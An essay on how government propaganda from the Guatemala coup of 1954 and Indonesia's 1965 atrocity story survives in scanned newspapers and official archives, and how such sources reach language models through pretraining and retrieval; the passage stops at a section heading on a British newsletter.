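# Old State Propaganda in Digitized Archives and How Language Models Handle It

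## State propaganda in old newspapers and why it reaches language models

State propaganda is material, true or false, that a government openly or secretly makes or steers to shape belief. A good deal of it from the twentieth century survives in ordinary newspapers, which printed it as news. Libraries, companies and volunteers have scanned many of those newspapers and turned the images into searchable text. Developers gather enormous quantities of such text to build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Historians have corrected many of the old stories, but they published the corrections in books, journals and archival volumes, and the scanned pages usually don't include them.

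One such page is from the Anaheim Bulletin (1954), the local daily in Anaheim, California, which led on 19 June 1954 with an air raid on Guatemala's capital. The story, a United Press dispatch from Honduras, cited an exiled Guatemalan leader who said that a 5,000-man anti-Communist army had taken several border towns. The dispatch described the invaders as Guatemalan exiles and refugees and reported that a shipment of arms from "Iron Curtain countries" had finally touched off the revolt.

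Forty-nine years later the US government published much of its own file in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952-1954, Guatemala* (2003). The volume shows that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran the overthrow and had first considered a plan to oust the Guatemalan president in 1951, well before the arms shipment. It also shows that the CIA staged a weapons find reported in the news that spring. On 6 May 1954 President Somoza of Nicaragua told the press that a large cache of weapons had been found on the Pacific coast after an unidentified submarine was sighted. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, quoting the historian Piero Gleijeses, records that the CIA had planted the weapons with Somoza's help and that they were stamped with a hammer and sickle.

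According to the State Department's *Telegram From the CIA Station*, a secret cable to the operation's headquarters in Florida, *Chicago Tribune* reporter Jules Dubois tried to check the submarine photograph by asking for the negative. His contact stalled by claiming to have given it to the US embassy. The CIA officers briefed the embassy's chief so that he would not deny this, and asked headquarters to send a developed negative as soon as possible.

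None of this proves that the CIA was behind the figure of 5,000 in the Anaheim paper. The real force numbered a few hundred, and the exile may have exaggerated without prompting. But a reader of the page in 1954 had no way to find out whether the CIA was involved, and a program that reads only the page today can't find out either.

A source can be authentic, prestigious and contemporary with the events it describes, and still be wrong because a state shaped it. The central question is how much weight a language model should give such a source's claims, and what it should tell a person who asks about the events.

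Two cases recur below. In June 1954 the CIA used a small army of exiles, a few aircraft and a radio campaign to force Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Arbenz, from office. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) describes how the agency jammed Guatemalan radio and broadcast fictitious reports of a rebel advance, and how troops at the front refused to fight the rebels because they feared an American invasion. In Indonesia in October 1965, after a group of soldiers killed six generals, newspapers under army control printed a false story that Communist women had mutilated the victims. The army and its allies then killed several hundred thousand people. The journalist Cobain (2026) writes in *Covert Operations* that secret British propaganda incited anti-communist sentiment that appears to have fueled the massacres.

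### Propaganda, error, censorship and bias

A planted story is a report that a government placed in the press while hiding its own part in it. The story of the Nicaraguan arms cache was planted, and it was also disinformation, which is false or misleading information that someone spreads knowing it to be so. But a government can also plant a true story, and private swindlers spread disinformation too.

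Some errors in digitized newspapers are accidental. The searchable text of the Anaheim page has "Teguciagalpa" for Tegucigalpa, the Honduran capital. A reader would have to check the scan to learn whether the typesetter made the error in 1954 or the software introduced it decades later.

Censorship occurs when an authority stops information from reaching the public. The same dispatch mentions "censored dispatches from Guatemala City", so Arbenz's government also influenced the day's news. Censorship is harder to spot than a false story, since readers can seldom tell that a paragraph is missing. Ordinary bias is the writer's or editor's own slant, without government direction. The dispatch calls Arbenz's government a "Red-tinted regime", and American reporters of the period hardly needed instructions to write that way.

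These categories differ in who acted and what they knew, and readers can rarely determine either from a story's wording. The claim about the 5,000-man army could have been a mistake, an exile's boast or a plant, and the wording would be the same in each case.

### White, grey and black propaganda

Propaganda is also classified as white, grey or black, depending on how it identifies its author. A government issues white propaganda under its own name, such as a broadcast on official radio. Grey propaganda leaves the author unclear, and black propaganda carries a false author's name.

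*Techniques of Covert Propaganda*, by the intelligence scholar Cormac, reproduces a top-secret British brief on the subject, written in 1960 for talks with American officials and released in 2019. The brief came from the Information Research Department (IRD), a propaganda unit that the Foreign Office ran from 1948 to 1977. One of its examples of black propaganda is a 1956 pamphlet, disguised as an Egyptian government leaflet, that proposed giving oil to friends but not to enemies. Copies reached American oil companies, and US officials recognized the pamphlet as black propaganda but did not work out who was behind it. Such forgeries took months to make, and their style, paper and printing had to match genuine documents. British missions abroad had standing instructions to collect letterheads and signatures. For grey propaganda, the brief lists editors, journalists and academics who took the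 IRD's material, contacts abroad whom it sometimes paid, and newspapers that it secretly owned or partly controlled.

Definitions of black propaganda differ. Cormac notes that scholars tend to define the shade of propaganda by how much it deceives, and that one standard textbook ties black propaganda to lies as well as to a false source. British officials classified operations by how traceable they were. They called an operation "disavowable" if Britain could deny it, perhaps with some embarrassment, and "black" only if it left no evidence of Western inspiration.

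Authorship is the better test for someone reading an archive, because it leaves open whether the content is true. The brief says that the forged pamphlets and letters had to expose some fact that the communists wished to conceal, and that the intelligence behind them had to be entirely correct. Such a forgery can be accurate on its main point and false only about who wrote it.

The distinction between grey and black propaganda is still unclear in practice. Cobain reports that after the IRD officially closed, its successor unit ran a features agency called Lion Features. The agency was supposedly based in Munich, where somebody would answer customers' calls, but Foreign Office staff in London produced all of its material. The 1960 brief had classed the control of news agencies as grey, but Lion Features looks black when judged by authorship, because it pretended to be independent and based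 in Munich.

### How one report fills many newspapers

Few newspapers can afford correspondents everywhere, so they buy wire stories from news agencies and print them whole or cut them to fit. This is how a paper in a California farming county got news from Honduras within a day. Five days later, the China Mail (1954) in Hong Kong carried a dispatch from the same Honduran city, apparently also from United Press, that repeated claims from the rebel headquarters about captured rail towns. The China Mail also ran a front-page report by Donald Ludlow, who had visited the rebels. Ludlow wrote that the war had so far been "largely a radio affair", with both sides making "impossible claims", and that the only fighting had been one skirmish. Some contemporaries therefore recognized that the claims were unreliable, and a reader's picture of the war depended on which report they believed.

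Agencies also relay one another. In January 1955 the New Zealand Press Association's *New Uprising in Guatemala* cited an Associated Press correspondent for the number of arrests. Its figure of ten dead came from an announcement by Carlos Castillo Armas, the rebel leader of 1954 and by then president. A government's own count thus reached New Zealand readers under the name of their national agency. (The dispatch did at least say whose count it was, and a shortened version could easily have dropped that.)

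A government that wants to place stories therefore gains a great deal from controlling a news agency. According to the British brief, controlled agencies such as the Arab News Agency could not compete with Associated Press, United Press or Reuters, but they could supply background material that the large agencies did not. By Cobain's account, Lion Features sent out an article every two days or so and before long had over 150 customers for its English service and over 100 for its French one. To seem genuine, the agency sent out harmless articles on African poets or the Tunisian football team alongside the political ones. Only some of the journalists who received the unit's material knew where it came from. Officials were pleased to see Chinese news agencies repeating items the unit had placed in African newspapers.

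According to Cobain, the IRD also secretly helped fund Reuters. This is a reason to scrutinize Reuters copy on subjects where the British government had a stake, but it does not show that any particular report was propaganda.

### Secret files and how historians read them

Much of what historians know about planted stories comes from declassification, the release of formerly secret government records, often with parts removed. It tends to happen in stages. In May 1997 the CIA released 1,400 pages on the Guatemalan coup. The Los Angeles Times' *Documents Reveal CIA Guatemala Assassination Plots* (1997) reported that the pages contained newly revealed proposals to kill dozens of political leaders, and that they were a fraction of what the agency still held back. The declassification review for the 2003 volume lasted from 1999 to 2002. Officials withheld 2 documents entirely, cut a paragraph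 or more from 9, and made small cuts, mostly of names and places, in 190 of the 287 documents published. The editors marked each gap in brackets. In the telegram about the submarine photograph, the location of the CIA station and the name of the man who stalled Dubois are still missing.

The reviewers' decisions can inform readers or mislead them. In 1983, the same State Department series published an earlier volume covering Guatemala after reviewers had removed every reference to the covert operation.

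To decide how far to trust a document, historians look at its provenance, meaning who made it, when, for what purpose, and who has held it since. The 2003 volume gives some of this in the first footnote to each document. The telegram's footnote lists a CIA box and folder number and the marking "Secret". The people who wrote the telegram were addressing colleagues who already knew that the arms were a plant, so they had no reason to keep up the pretense. This makes the telegram very strong evidence of who was behind the cache.

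The officers' account is weaker on how well the trick worked. They wrote that press, public and diplomats had at first accepted the story completely, but that about 70 percent of the people they had since discussed it with did not believe it. That percentage comes from conversations, and the officers were arguing for a second fake discovery to shore up the first. Gleijeses, looking back on the affair, judged the ploy too crude to have had much propaganda value and found that it got only limited attention, so the officers may have been describing only the people around them.

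### Three meanings of "authoritative"

People who call a source authoritative may mean that the document is authentic, that its publisher deserves respect, or that a particular claim in it is reliable. People often don't distinguish these meanings, but state propaganda can have some of these qualities without the others. The Anaheim page is an authentic newspaper page of 19 June 1954, and United Press was one of the world's largest news agencies, but the army of 5,000 did not exist. The State Department's 1983 volume was an authentic official publication in a distinguished series, but it left out the main fact about the coup. Conversely, a British forgery could be fake from letterhead to signature and still reveal something true about a communist organization.

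A model that rates a story as reliable because the document is authentic or the publisher is reputable will do worst with planted stories that reached respected newspapers, which are the ones governments put the most effort into.

### How a language model takes in old text

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text from a large collection of web pages, books and other documents. Software splits the documents into short pieces called tokens. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. If many scanned newspapers mention a 5,000-man army, the model gets better at producing that phrase, and it learns a historian's correction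 in the same way if the collection includes it. A newspaper's name and date are just more tokens, and they can disappear when software cuts a page into passages. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) summarizes a study in *Nature* whose researchers found that state-controlled media affect models' answers and warn that the process "severs information and opinion from their source". Developers seldom disclose their full collections, so it is usually impossible to tell whether a given model was trained on a given page.

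A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training then shapes how it answers people. Developers give the model examples of good replies, have people or other programs grade its attempts, and adjust it toward the replies that score well. This can teach the model to say where a claim comes from or to admit doubt. Developers cannot cover every disputed event in history, so an answer about the Nicaraguan arms cache will depend mostly on general habits from post-training and on whatever the model happened to learn in pretraining.

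Retrieval means giving a model documents to read when it answers. If someone asks about weapons found in Nicaragua in 1954, a search program picks out pages that seem to match and adds their text to the question. It can also include the newspaper's name and date, which is an advantage over pretraining. But the answer then depends on what the search finds. Newspapers described the affair in the plain words a person would use to ask about it, while the CIA's officers called the planted cache WASHTUB and Nicaragua KMFLUSH. A search may well return the 1954 story and miss the telegram that exposes it.

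## Hidden authorship and omitted facts in the record of Guatemala 1954

The arms planted in Nicaragua were the crudest deception of the Guatemalan coup, and they fooled fewer people than the CIA hoped. Other distortions lasted longer. Officials steered news reports, sometimes without adding anything false, and their influence was hidden from readers. The State Department later published an official collection of documents that left out the CIA, an omission that can create a false picture even when every statement is true. After Arbenz fell, CIA officers searched his government's papers for proof that Moscow had controlled him. Papers selected for such a purpose can mislead even if they are all genuine.

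### The coup and the fruit company

Guatemala's reforms began in 1944 with the fall of the dictator Jorge Ubico. Arbenz won the presidency in 1950 and pushed through a law that divided large estates among small farmers. The United Fruit Company of Boston lost over 200,000 acres, more than any other owner (Day 2000, *The United States Media and the Guatemalan Coup d'etat of 1954*). President Eisenhower authorized the CIA's operation, code-named PBSUCCESS, in August 1953. Its budget was $2.7 million (Doyle and Kornbluh 1997, *CIA and Assassinations*). In May 1954 the freighter Alfhem delivered Czechoslovak arms to Guatemala, which gave Washington a pretext. On 18 June the exiled colonel Carlos Castillo Armas led about 480 men across the border, and nine days later Arbenz resigned.

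United Fruit had been trying to influence American opinion for some time, with the help of the publicist Edward Bernays. *Topic Background*, a teaching guide from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describes carefully planned press tours for influential and sympathetic reporters, including writers for *Time*, the *Christian Science Monitor*, the *New York Times* and *U.S. News and World Report*.

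A company ran these tours, so they were not state propaganda, and the company and the CIA did not always get along. The State Department's 2003 documentary volume, *Foreign Relations, Guatemala, 1952-1954*, includes the record of a CIA meeting on 9 June 1954 at which officers discussed "the latest Corcoran attacks against the Agency". Thomas Corcoran was United Fruit's lobbyist in Washington, and the officers believed he was trying to penetrate the operation and threatening to make trouble for the CIA in Congress.

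In a telegram of 27 June, printed in the State Department volume, CIA headquarters recommended that the agency's own radio station criticize United Fruit once more. Headquarters reported that people had noticed Castillo Armas never attacked the company and had concluded that he was its man. Hostility to United Fruit was therefore not reliable evidence that a broadcast was free of American influence.

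### Radio, rumors and unsigned articles

The CIA ran a radio station called the Voice of Liberation from outside Guatemala but claimed it was broadcasting from inside the country. Because its authorship was hidden, the station was black propaganda. According to the State Department volume, the operation's Florida headquarters asked Washington shortly before the invasion for a steady supply of articles, scripts, statistics and pictures. The officers wanted accounts of atrocities by Soviet troops, preferably in Asia, because they thought these might impress Latin American audiences more than European examples. They also suggested that a well-known Latin American professor might write a study showing that business and government in the United States were not closely linked, perhaps on a grant from a major foundation. Much of this material could have been true, but readers would not have learned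 who had ordered it.

Rumors were even harder to trace. The New York Times (2003) printed a selection of the CIA's cables, including instructions to "Add rumors of your own, following the day-by-day changes in the situation." If a reporter heard such a rumor in a café and attributed it to talk in the capital, the attribution would have been accurate but would not have shown that the rumor came from a CIA operation.

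The clearest surviving example of a text written to be planted in the media is "Kremlin Coordination of Guatemalan Moves", an article by the US Information Agency, the government's overseas publicity service. On 25 June 1954 the agency sent it to posts in eight Latin American capitals for placement "in radio or press without attribution". Its main evidence was that the Soviet delegate to the United Nations had demanded a Security Council meeting a few minutes after the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, had already called one at Guatemala's request. The article presented the Soviet demand as a slip that exposed a master plan.

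An editor who checked the sequence of events would have found it correct. But both men were responding to Guatemala's request, so the few minutes between them prove very little. The State Department volume has the full text of the article, but the telegram does not list the newspapers that used it. A researcher could search newspapers from those eight cities for phrases from the article.

Officials could also steer the news by arranging an event for reporters to cover. On 26 June the CIA urged the American ambassador in Guatemala, John Peurifoy, to announce plans to evacuate US citizens. Its officers wrote that the details of any departures were "less important than shock effect of announcement". A newspaper that accurately reported such an announcement would have helped to frighten Arbenz's supporters.

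### What American newspapers and magazines printed

In January 1954 Arbenz's government announced that it had discovered a plot against it and accused the United States, United Fruit and President Somoza of Nicaragua. The central charge was right, since PBSUCCESS had begun five months earlier. American reporters mostly dismissed it. Sydney Gruson of the *New York Times* wrote that the accusations were meant to frighten Arbenz's opponents. On 8 February *Time* called them "a sort of Reichstag fire in reverse, masterminded in Moscow". A week later *Newsweek* printed a map showing the short distances from Guatemala to the United States and the Panama Canal.

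In March the Organization of American States met in Caracas, where Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted a resolution against communism in the Americas. The Foreign Service Journal reports that the *Times* ran a story headlined "How the Communists Won Control in Guatemala" four days before a meeting of the organization. The resolution passed by seventeen votes to one. Day attributes the result to American economic pressure, while Gruson called it "a measure of the trust Latin America has developed for the United States".

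Coverage varied, even within one newspaper. A *Times* editorial on 5 March argued that the most democratic Latin American states were the least willing to be drawn into the communism issue. During the invasion, the *Christian Science Monitor* printed opposing views on consecutive days. On 22 June Joseph Harsch defended the coup by arguing that the Soviets used the same methods. On 23 June William Frye wrote that Lodge had put up a "diplomatic shield" for the invaders by delaying a Security Council meeting. The *Monitor* then called for a UN inquiry, even if the facts embarrassed the United States, while the *Times* backed Lodge.

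On 12 July, after the coup, *Time* described Peurifoy driving through empty streets with a Colt in a shoulder holster. *Newsweek* denied on 26 July that the United States had been involved, while Bernard Rosen in *The Nation* of 31 July accused Washington of instigating the overthrow. Castillo Armas then won over 99 percent of the vote in a rigged plebiscite, and *Time* assured readers on 4 October that he "could have won a free and secret ballot just as easily".

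Day concludes that the American press supported its government "almost absolutely", but the quotations support a slightly weaker claim. Day read five publications and chose telling passages without counting articles, and several of those passages are critical. Almost all of the writers still accepted that Arbenz's government was under communist control, and few asked who had supplied that idea. Day doubts that Bernays or anyone else could have manipulated so many reputable journalists, and thinks that most of them shared their readers' Cold War fears. If Day is right, a newspaper could repeat the government's line without any official having placed it there.

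The CIA was unhappy with the coverage. On 27 June Frank Wisner, who ran its covert operations, drafted a telegram passing on a private message about "serious distortion of Guatemalan developments in US and foreign press". The message's unnamed sender praised a *Time* cover story as excellent but almost unique, and complained of an Agence France-Presse report that Scandinavian newspapers had picked up. The telegram, printed in the State Department volume, makes it hard to believe that the agency controlled the press as a whole.

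### How the *Times* kept Gruson out of Guatemala

Gruson had dismissed the Guatemalan government's accusations in the winter, and the government expelled him for "defamation". He was back by May, and on 21 May he reported that the American outcry over the Alfhem "appears to have boomeranged" by uniting Guatemalans behind Arbenz. Six days later, at the White House, John Foster Dulles called him "a very dangerous character" whose reporting had done great harm. Gwertzman (1984), in *U.S. Tells of '54 Guatemala Invasion*, found the remark in the official record of the meeting. Eisenhower added that he often thought the *Times* was the least trustworthy newspaper in the country on matters he knew about personally.

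Allen Dulles, the secretary's brother and the director of the CIA, asked the newspaper to keep its reporter out of Guatemala, and it agreed. *Allen Dulles and Covert Intervention* confirms that the *Times* complied, but adds that the paper showed considerable caution in its internal deliberations. Dulles also wrote to the publisher about Guatemala. The CIA has since released the two-page *Letter to Arthur Hays Sulzberger from Allen W. Dulles* (1954). Gruson, by 1984 a senior executive of the company, told Gwertzman that the brothers "did manage to keep me out of Guatemala for the actual invasion". He did not think his career had suffered.

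The affair is good evidence that the CIA could influence a leading newspaper, but weak evidence that the newspaper routinely did as the agency asked. It also kept the dispatches that Gruson would have written from Guatemala that June out of the record, an omission that no reader of the *Times* could have detected. Those dispatches cannot be recovered, whereas a researcher may one day trace a planted article to its author.

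### An official volume without the CIA

*Foreign Relations of the United States* is the State Department's official record of American diplomacy, and historians everywhere use it. Between 1974 and 1977, the department's historians compiled the volume covering Guatemala. The compiler had seen some CIA records and included references to the covert operation, but reviewers later removed them. According to the State Department's *Preface* to the 2003 volume, the compiler knew the result was "incomplete and flawed". After an internal debate, the department published it without warning readers that its account of Guatemala was distorted.

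*The Erosion of Transparency, 1978–1985*, a chapter of the State Department's history of the series, gives the reasons for such cuts. In 1980 officials ordered a second secrecy review of eighteen unpublished compilations that reviewers had already cleared. The department's historians pointed out that memoirs, leaks and congressional reports had already revealed much of what the CIA wanted to withhold. CIA officials answered that official disclosure was different. They argued that confirming leaks would let anyone who stole a document force the government to authenticate it, and might harm former sources. The reputation of the series was also one of the CIA's reasons for keeping facts out of it, since publication there, one CIA official wrote, "leaves no doubt as to its veracity".

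The volume appeared at the end of 1983, and Gwertzman reported on it in the *Times* a few days later. By then specialists knew about the CIA's role. In his memoirs, Eisenhower had mentioned supplying bombers to the rebels, and two books on the coup had come out in 1982. The volume's introduction contained a general caution that secrecy rules had prevented full documentation, and it referred researchers to the CIA and the Defense Department. But an official admitted that those agencies would turn away a historian who asked for files on covert activity in Guatemala.

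The volume came closest to the truth in a diary entry by Eisenhower's press secretary. Hagerty (1954), in *Excerpt From the Diary of James C. Hagerty*, noted on the day of the invasion that Allen Dulles had called early to say that his organization expected an anti-communist uprising in Guatemala. Hagerty added, "Officially we don't know anything about it." A reader who already knew about PBSUCCESS would recognize a reference to the covert operation, but anyone else could take the entry as a remark about good intelligence work.

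Critical reviews followed, and partly in response Congress passed a law in 1991 requiring the series to be "thorough, accurate, and reliable". The State Department had already adopted similar principles in 1925, including a rule against omitting facts to conceal a defect in policy. The new law also ordered other agencies to give the department's historians full access to relevant records, and it strengthened a committee of outside scholars. Around the same time, CIA directors acknowledged eleven early Cold War operations. The better access led to the 2003 supplement on Guatemala.

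The supplement does not reprint the documents in the 1983 volume, and its editors advised readers to use the two together. The department also put the 1983 volume on its website, so a person or a program can still collect that incomplete account without the supplement.

### Papers collected to prove a case

The coup drew fierce criticism abroad, and the CIA wanted evidence to answer it. Within a week or so of Arbenz's resignation, its officers began an operation called PBHISTORY. They collected papers from his home and from trade unions, the police and the communist party. Headquarters stressed that it wanted anything linking Guatemala's government or communists to Moscow or Prague.

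*The Books the CIA Burned in Guatemala* (Cal, 2015) reports that by August the team had twelve American officers, who called themselves the Social Research Group. They worked from the offices of Castillo Armas's National Committee for the Defense Against Communism, which the CIA secretly funded. By 28 September they had gone through about 500,000 documents, put 50,000 on microfilm, and photographed the 2,095 they judged important enough, or about four in every thousand. They also issued 750 photographs for propaganda abroad and burned around half of the paper they had gathered.

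The usual method was to pick a document that could look incriminating, write an explanation to go with it, and let the Guatemalan committee release both to the press. The document was normally real, but readers could not see who had selected it, who had written the explanation, or what the other papers in the pile contained.

The CIA also supplied documents to a US House committee under Charles Kersten, which held hearings in September and October 1954. The members had not been officially told of the agency's role in the coup, and Allen Dulles hoped the documents would keep them from exposing it by accident. The committee's final report stated, without evidence, that Arbenz's government had acted on Soviet orders. It also repeated the claim that Soviet weapons had arrived by submarine, a story the CIA itself had planted that spring.

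PBHISTORY failed at its main task. In October 1954 the CIA conceded that its officers had found "very few" damaging documents, and none showed Soviet control. This failure is fairly strong evidence against Soviet control, because the searchers badly wanted to find signs of it and had the new government's help. The evidence is not conclusive, since officials had destroyed some sensitive papers and looters had reached many offices before the searchers did.

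Meanwhile, the Guatemalan authorities were reducing the surviving record of the other side. Cal cites newspaper reports from December 1954 of a commission that planned to keep one copy of each confiscated book and burn the rest in public. The commission's lists included a chronicle of early nineteenth-century Central America and a guide to measuring school performance.

In 1956 the CIA gave Ronald Schneider, then a graduate student at Princeton, access to the seized papers. His book *Communism in Guatemala, 1944-1954*, published in 1959 (some bibliographies give 1958), drew heavily on them and on interviews in Mexico and Guatemala. Schneider credited the Guatemalan committee with collecting the documents, but did not mention the CIA's money or explain how the papers had reached the United States. His publisher and research institute both received CIA funds, though he may not have known it.

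Yet the book did not contain what the agency had been looking for. According to Cal, Schneider found that Guatemala's communists included supporters of Soviet policy but had acted without outside help. Other historians have placed Schneider among the scholars who thought Washington had judged the communist threat correctly. The two descriptions are compatible, because a local party can be powerful without taking orders from abroad. Day, a strong critic of the coup, also cites Schneider as a source for the fact that union leaders were not members of Arbenz's government. A collection's tainted origin is a reason to check what the collectors left out, but some of the documents, and some books based on them, may still be useful.

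### What historians agree on and what they dispute

No serious historian now doubts that the CIA organized the overthrow. One of the most damaging accounts is an official history by Nicholas Cullather, a historian the CIA hired for a year and gave access to its files. His study, which the agency received in 1994, found that the operation had barely succeeded. Doyle and Kornbluh summarize a passage in which CIA officers told Eisenhower in a briefing after the victory that only one of their rebels had died. Agency records put the number at four dozen or more. Officials can therefore lie in secret as well as in public, and a historian who had only the minutes of that briefing would get the death toll badly wrong.

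The propaganda about Arbenz's politics contained some truth. A CIA informant in 1952 was "quite certain" that Arbenz did not share the communists' ideas and traced his reforms to the American New Deal, according to the report reproduced in UMBC's *Guatemalan Coup*. But Piero Gleijeses later interviewed Arbenz's widow and José Manuel Fortuny, who had led the communist party. He concluded in *Shattered Hope* (1991) that Arbenz had come to sympathize with the communists, relied on their leaders as close advisers, and worked with them on the land reform.

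Gleijeses did not find that Moscow directed Guatemala's communists. In a conversation that an American diplomat recorded, also in the UMBC material, Arbenz called them "local" and described Fortuny as honest. The diplomat dismissed this as the usual line, but later evidence largely supports the claim that they were local. Day gives the party 532 registered members and calls it the smallest of the four in the governing coalition, although communists ran the land reform administration and much of the labor movement. It was therefore accurate to call Arbenz close to the communists, but not to call him a Soviet puppet.

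Historians still disagree about how much United Fruit mattered. *Bitter Fruit* (1982), by Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer, gave the company's lobbying a large role. Gleijeses put more weight on fear of communism. Fortuny agreed, and said that the Americans would have overthrown the government "even if we had grown no bananas". The Foreign Service Journal quotes him alongside John Foster Dulles, who said shortly before the coup that a settlement with the company would leave the communist problem unchanged. Dulles had an obvious motive to say so. Fortuny had much less reason to play down the company's role, so his testimony is more persuasive, though he could only guess at what American officials were thinking.

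Some questions may stay open because the files are incomplete. The CIA's *Guatemala* collection has grown to over 14,000 pages, but Doyle and Kornbluh estimated that the agency held 100,000 or more. A CIA historian concluded that the agency never acted on its proposals to kill Guatemalan leaders. But the agency deleted every name from the target lists before releasing them, so outside researchers cannot compare the lists with the people who died during and after the coup.

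## A fabricated atrocity story in Indonesia 1965

Most of the false reports from Guatemala in 1954 concerned things that were hard to check afterwards, such as the size of a rebel column or the source of a rumor. In its propaganda of October 1965, the Indonesian army made a claim about the injuries on a handful of dead bodies, even though doctors had examined the bodies. The doctors' reports stayed unpublished until 1987.

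### From the kidnappings to the massacres

In the early 1960s President Sukarno balanced the army against the Indonesian Communist Party, the PKI. In *Impunity and Reenactment* (2013), the Indonesia scholar Benedict Anderson writes that the party had over three million members and perhaps eighteen million more followers in its mass organizations, but no armed force of its own. Gerwani, a women's organization loosely affiliated with the party, campaigned for literacy, labor and women's rights.

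Before dawn on 1 October 1965, soldiers of the presidential guard kidnapped and killed six generals and a lieutenant, whom they had seized in place of a seventh general, Nasution. They threw the bodies down a disused well at Lubang Buaya, a training ground on air force land in Jakarta. At 7 a.m. the group behind the kidnappings, the September 30th Movement, announced on national radio that it had protected Sukarno from a coup by a "Council of Generals", but didn't mention any deaths. *Remembering 1965 against the politics of erasure* (Priyandita, 2025) describes a Gerwani member in Bandung, about 200 kilometers away, who heard the news that morning and felt relieved, because Sukarno was her movement's ally.

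By evening Major General Suharto, whom the Movement had not targeted, controlled the capital and the radio station. He soon blamed the PKI. The army and its civilian allies began killing communists in Aceh, in northern Sumatra, in the second week of October. Robinson (2017) writes in *Down to the Very Roots* that para-commandos reached Central Java on 18 October, and that mass killings began in East Java and North Sumatra in early November, in Bali in December and on the island of Flores in February 1966. In March Sukarno signed over his powers to Suharto, who ruled until 1998.

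Nobody counted the dead, and Zurbuchen gives a range of estimates from 100,000 to 1 million. Wieringa (2009), in *Sexual Slander and the 1965-1966 Mass Killings in Indonesia*, attributes a figure of about 500,000 to the historian Robert Cribb and one of over a million to Amnesty International. Sarwo Edhie, who commanded the para-commandos, boasted of three million. Sukarno thought that 87,000 had died, according to *Kenjataan2 (“Facts”)*, a Deception in High Places web page where the researcher Nicholas Gilby presents declassified British files. An Indonesian army liaison officer told British attachés that the toll was probably around half a million, and many historians now use a figure close to that. The army also detained about a million people without trial.

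### Seven bodies and a story about razor blades

Soldiers recovered the bodies from the well on 4 October according to Robinson, or 3 October according to Anderson. Robinson's date is more likely, because Suharto used the occasion to address the nation on radio and television on the 4th. Forensic doctors examined the dead and addressed their reports to Suharto personally. They found gunshot wounds, as well as heavy blunt injuries that could have come from rifle butts or the fall down the well. Nobody had gouged out the victims' eyes or cut off their genitals.

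In his broadcast, Suharto accused Gerwani and the PKI's youth organization of "barbaric actions" against the generals. The next day, army newspapers printed his words beside photographs of the decomposing bodies. Anderson reports that the media used blurred and retouched pictures. On 11 October, *Berita Yudha*, an army daily, reported that the killers had gouged out eyes and cut off genitals. In the version that spread across the country, Gerwani women had danced naked around the captives, castrated them with razor blades and put out their eyes with ice-picks.

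Much of the detail in the story came from interrogators. About 70 women and girls had been at Lubang Buaya that night, most of them for training connected with Sukarno's campaign against the new state of Malaysia. Only a few belonged to Gerwani. Survivors later told an interviewer that they had woken to shouting, watched soldiers beat and shoot the captives, and run away in terror. They said that soldiers later arrested them and tortured them until they agreed to anything. One said her jailers made her undress and dance while they took photographs, which the army later used as proof of the naked dance. The women had every reason to deny the charge, but the autopsies support their denial of the mutilation, and Wieringa points out that prosecutors never charged any woman with taking part in the murders.

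Robinson is certain that Suharto and other top officers knew the story was false, because the autopsies existed. This is close to proof in Suharto's case, since the doctors had written to him. The inference is weaker for the editors, preachers and local officials who repeated the story, and many of them probably believed it. Some added to it, as in Bali, where officials claimed that a senior Gerwani member had confessed under interrogation to a plan in which women would sell themselves to soldiers for weapons, then murder and castrate the soldiers. The local newspaper also printed this claim.

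The army used the same language to justify killing women. Robinson quotes a US embassy cable from November 1965 that relayed an army account of para-commandos meeting nine women on the road into Surakarta. The women reportedly insulted the soldiers and would not let them pass. The army's information bureau called them "Gerwani witches" and said their refusal to give way had forced the soldiers to "terminate" the women's breathing.

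Historians disagree about how much the story contributed to the massacres as a whole. Wieringa thinks the sexual slander played a very large part in triggering them and criticizes other scholars for neglecting it. But according to Jess Melvin's study of army records, public killings in Aceh began on 7 October, four days before *Berita Yudha* printed the mutilation claim, so that article can't have triggered the first of them. Suharto's broadcast came earlier, however, and the full story was circulating well before the worst of the killing in Java and Bali.

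### An army with a monopoly on news

At 11 a.m. on 1 October, two army officers visited the Islamic newspaper *Suara Islam* and told the editors to withdraw a story about the Movement that had already gone to the printer. Robinson writes that within 24 hours of the kidnappings, the army had closed virtually every newspaper in the country that it didn't own or control. It kept its own *Angkatan Bersendjata* and *Berita Yudha* open, and soon let some others reappear under strict guidance from its information office. One prominent editor recalled that "no neutrality was permitted" and that officers told him and his colleagues that anybody who printed criticism of the campaign would count as an ally of the PKI.

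On 19 October the British ambassador reported to London that press and radio had been "entirely in army hands" since 2 October and had steadily carried items on the PKI's guilt. Radio mattered most because it reached ordinary homes, while newspapers reached the politicians and clerics who shaped opinion. Sukarno, who was still president, tried to tell the public what the autopsies had found, but he no longer had a press to print it, and his correction had little effect.

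The army also reported finding PKI documents with plans for massacres, holes dug as mass graves for the party's enemies, and caches of weapons. Apart from some guns, the weapons were knives, sickles, machetes and ice-picks of the kind found in almost any Indonesian home. Robinson notes that prosecutors introduced none of the documents at the trials of PKI leaders that began in early 1966. Many of the killers later said these discoveries had made them feel they must kill or be killed.

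As part of the campaign, the army also called the Movement "Gestapu", to recall the Gestapo, while Sukarno insisted on the neutral "Gestok", from the Indonesian for "1 October Movement". Anderson observes that the word order behind "Gestapu" is impossible in Indonesian but perfect in English, and adds that few Indonesian generals knew English that well. He seems to be hinting that a foreigner coined the name. This is weak evidence, because an Indonesian officer who wanted the pun would have had to use the same word order.

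One communist newspaper, the PKI's daily *Harian Rakyat*, did appear on 2 October. The Movement had already collapsed, but the paper ran an editorial supporting it. Robinson calls this the only documentary evidence the army had of the party's involvement, and he finds it suspicious. He thinks the army either lured the editors into publishing or had somebody else write the editorial. He has no document showing this and bases his case on the odd timing. A CIA report suggested that the editorial must have been written beforehand, which would allow an innocent explanation for the timing. So even with an authentic, correctly dated copy of the newspaper, it is unclear who was speaking for the party.

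### A British newsletter from "Indonesian patriots"

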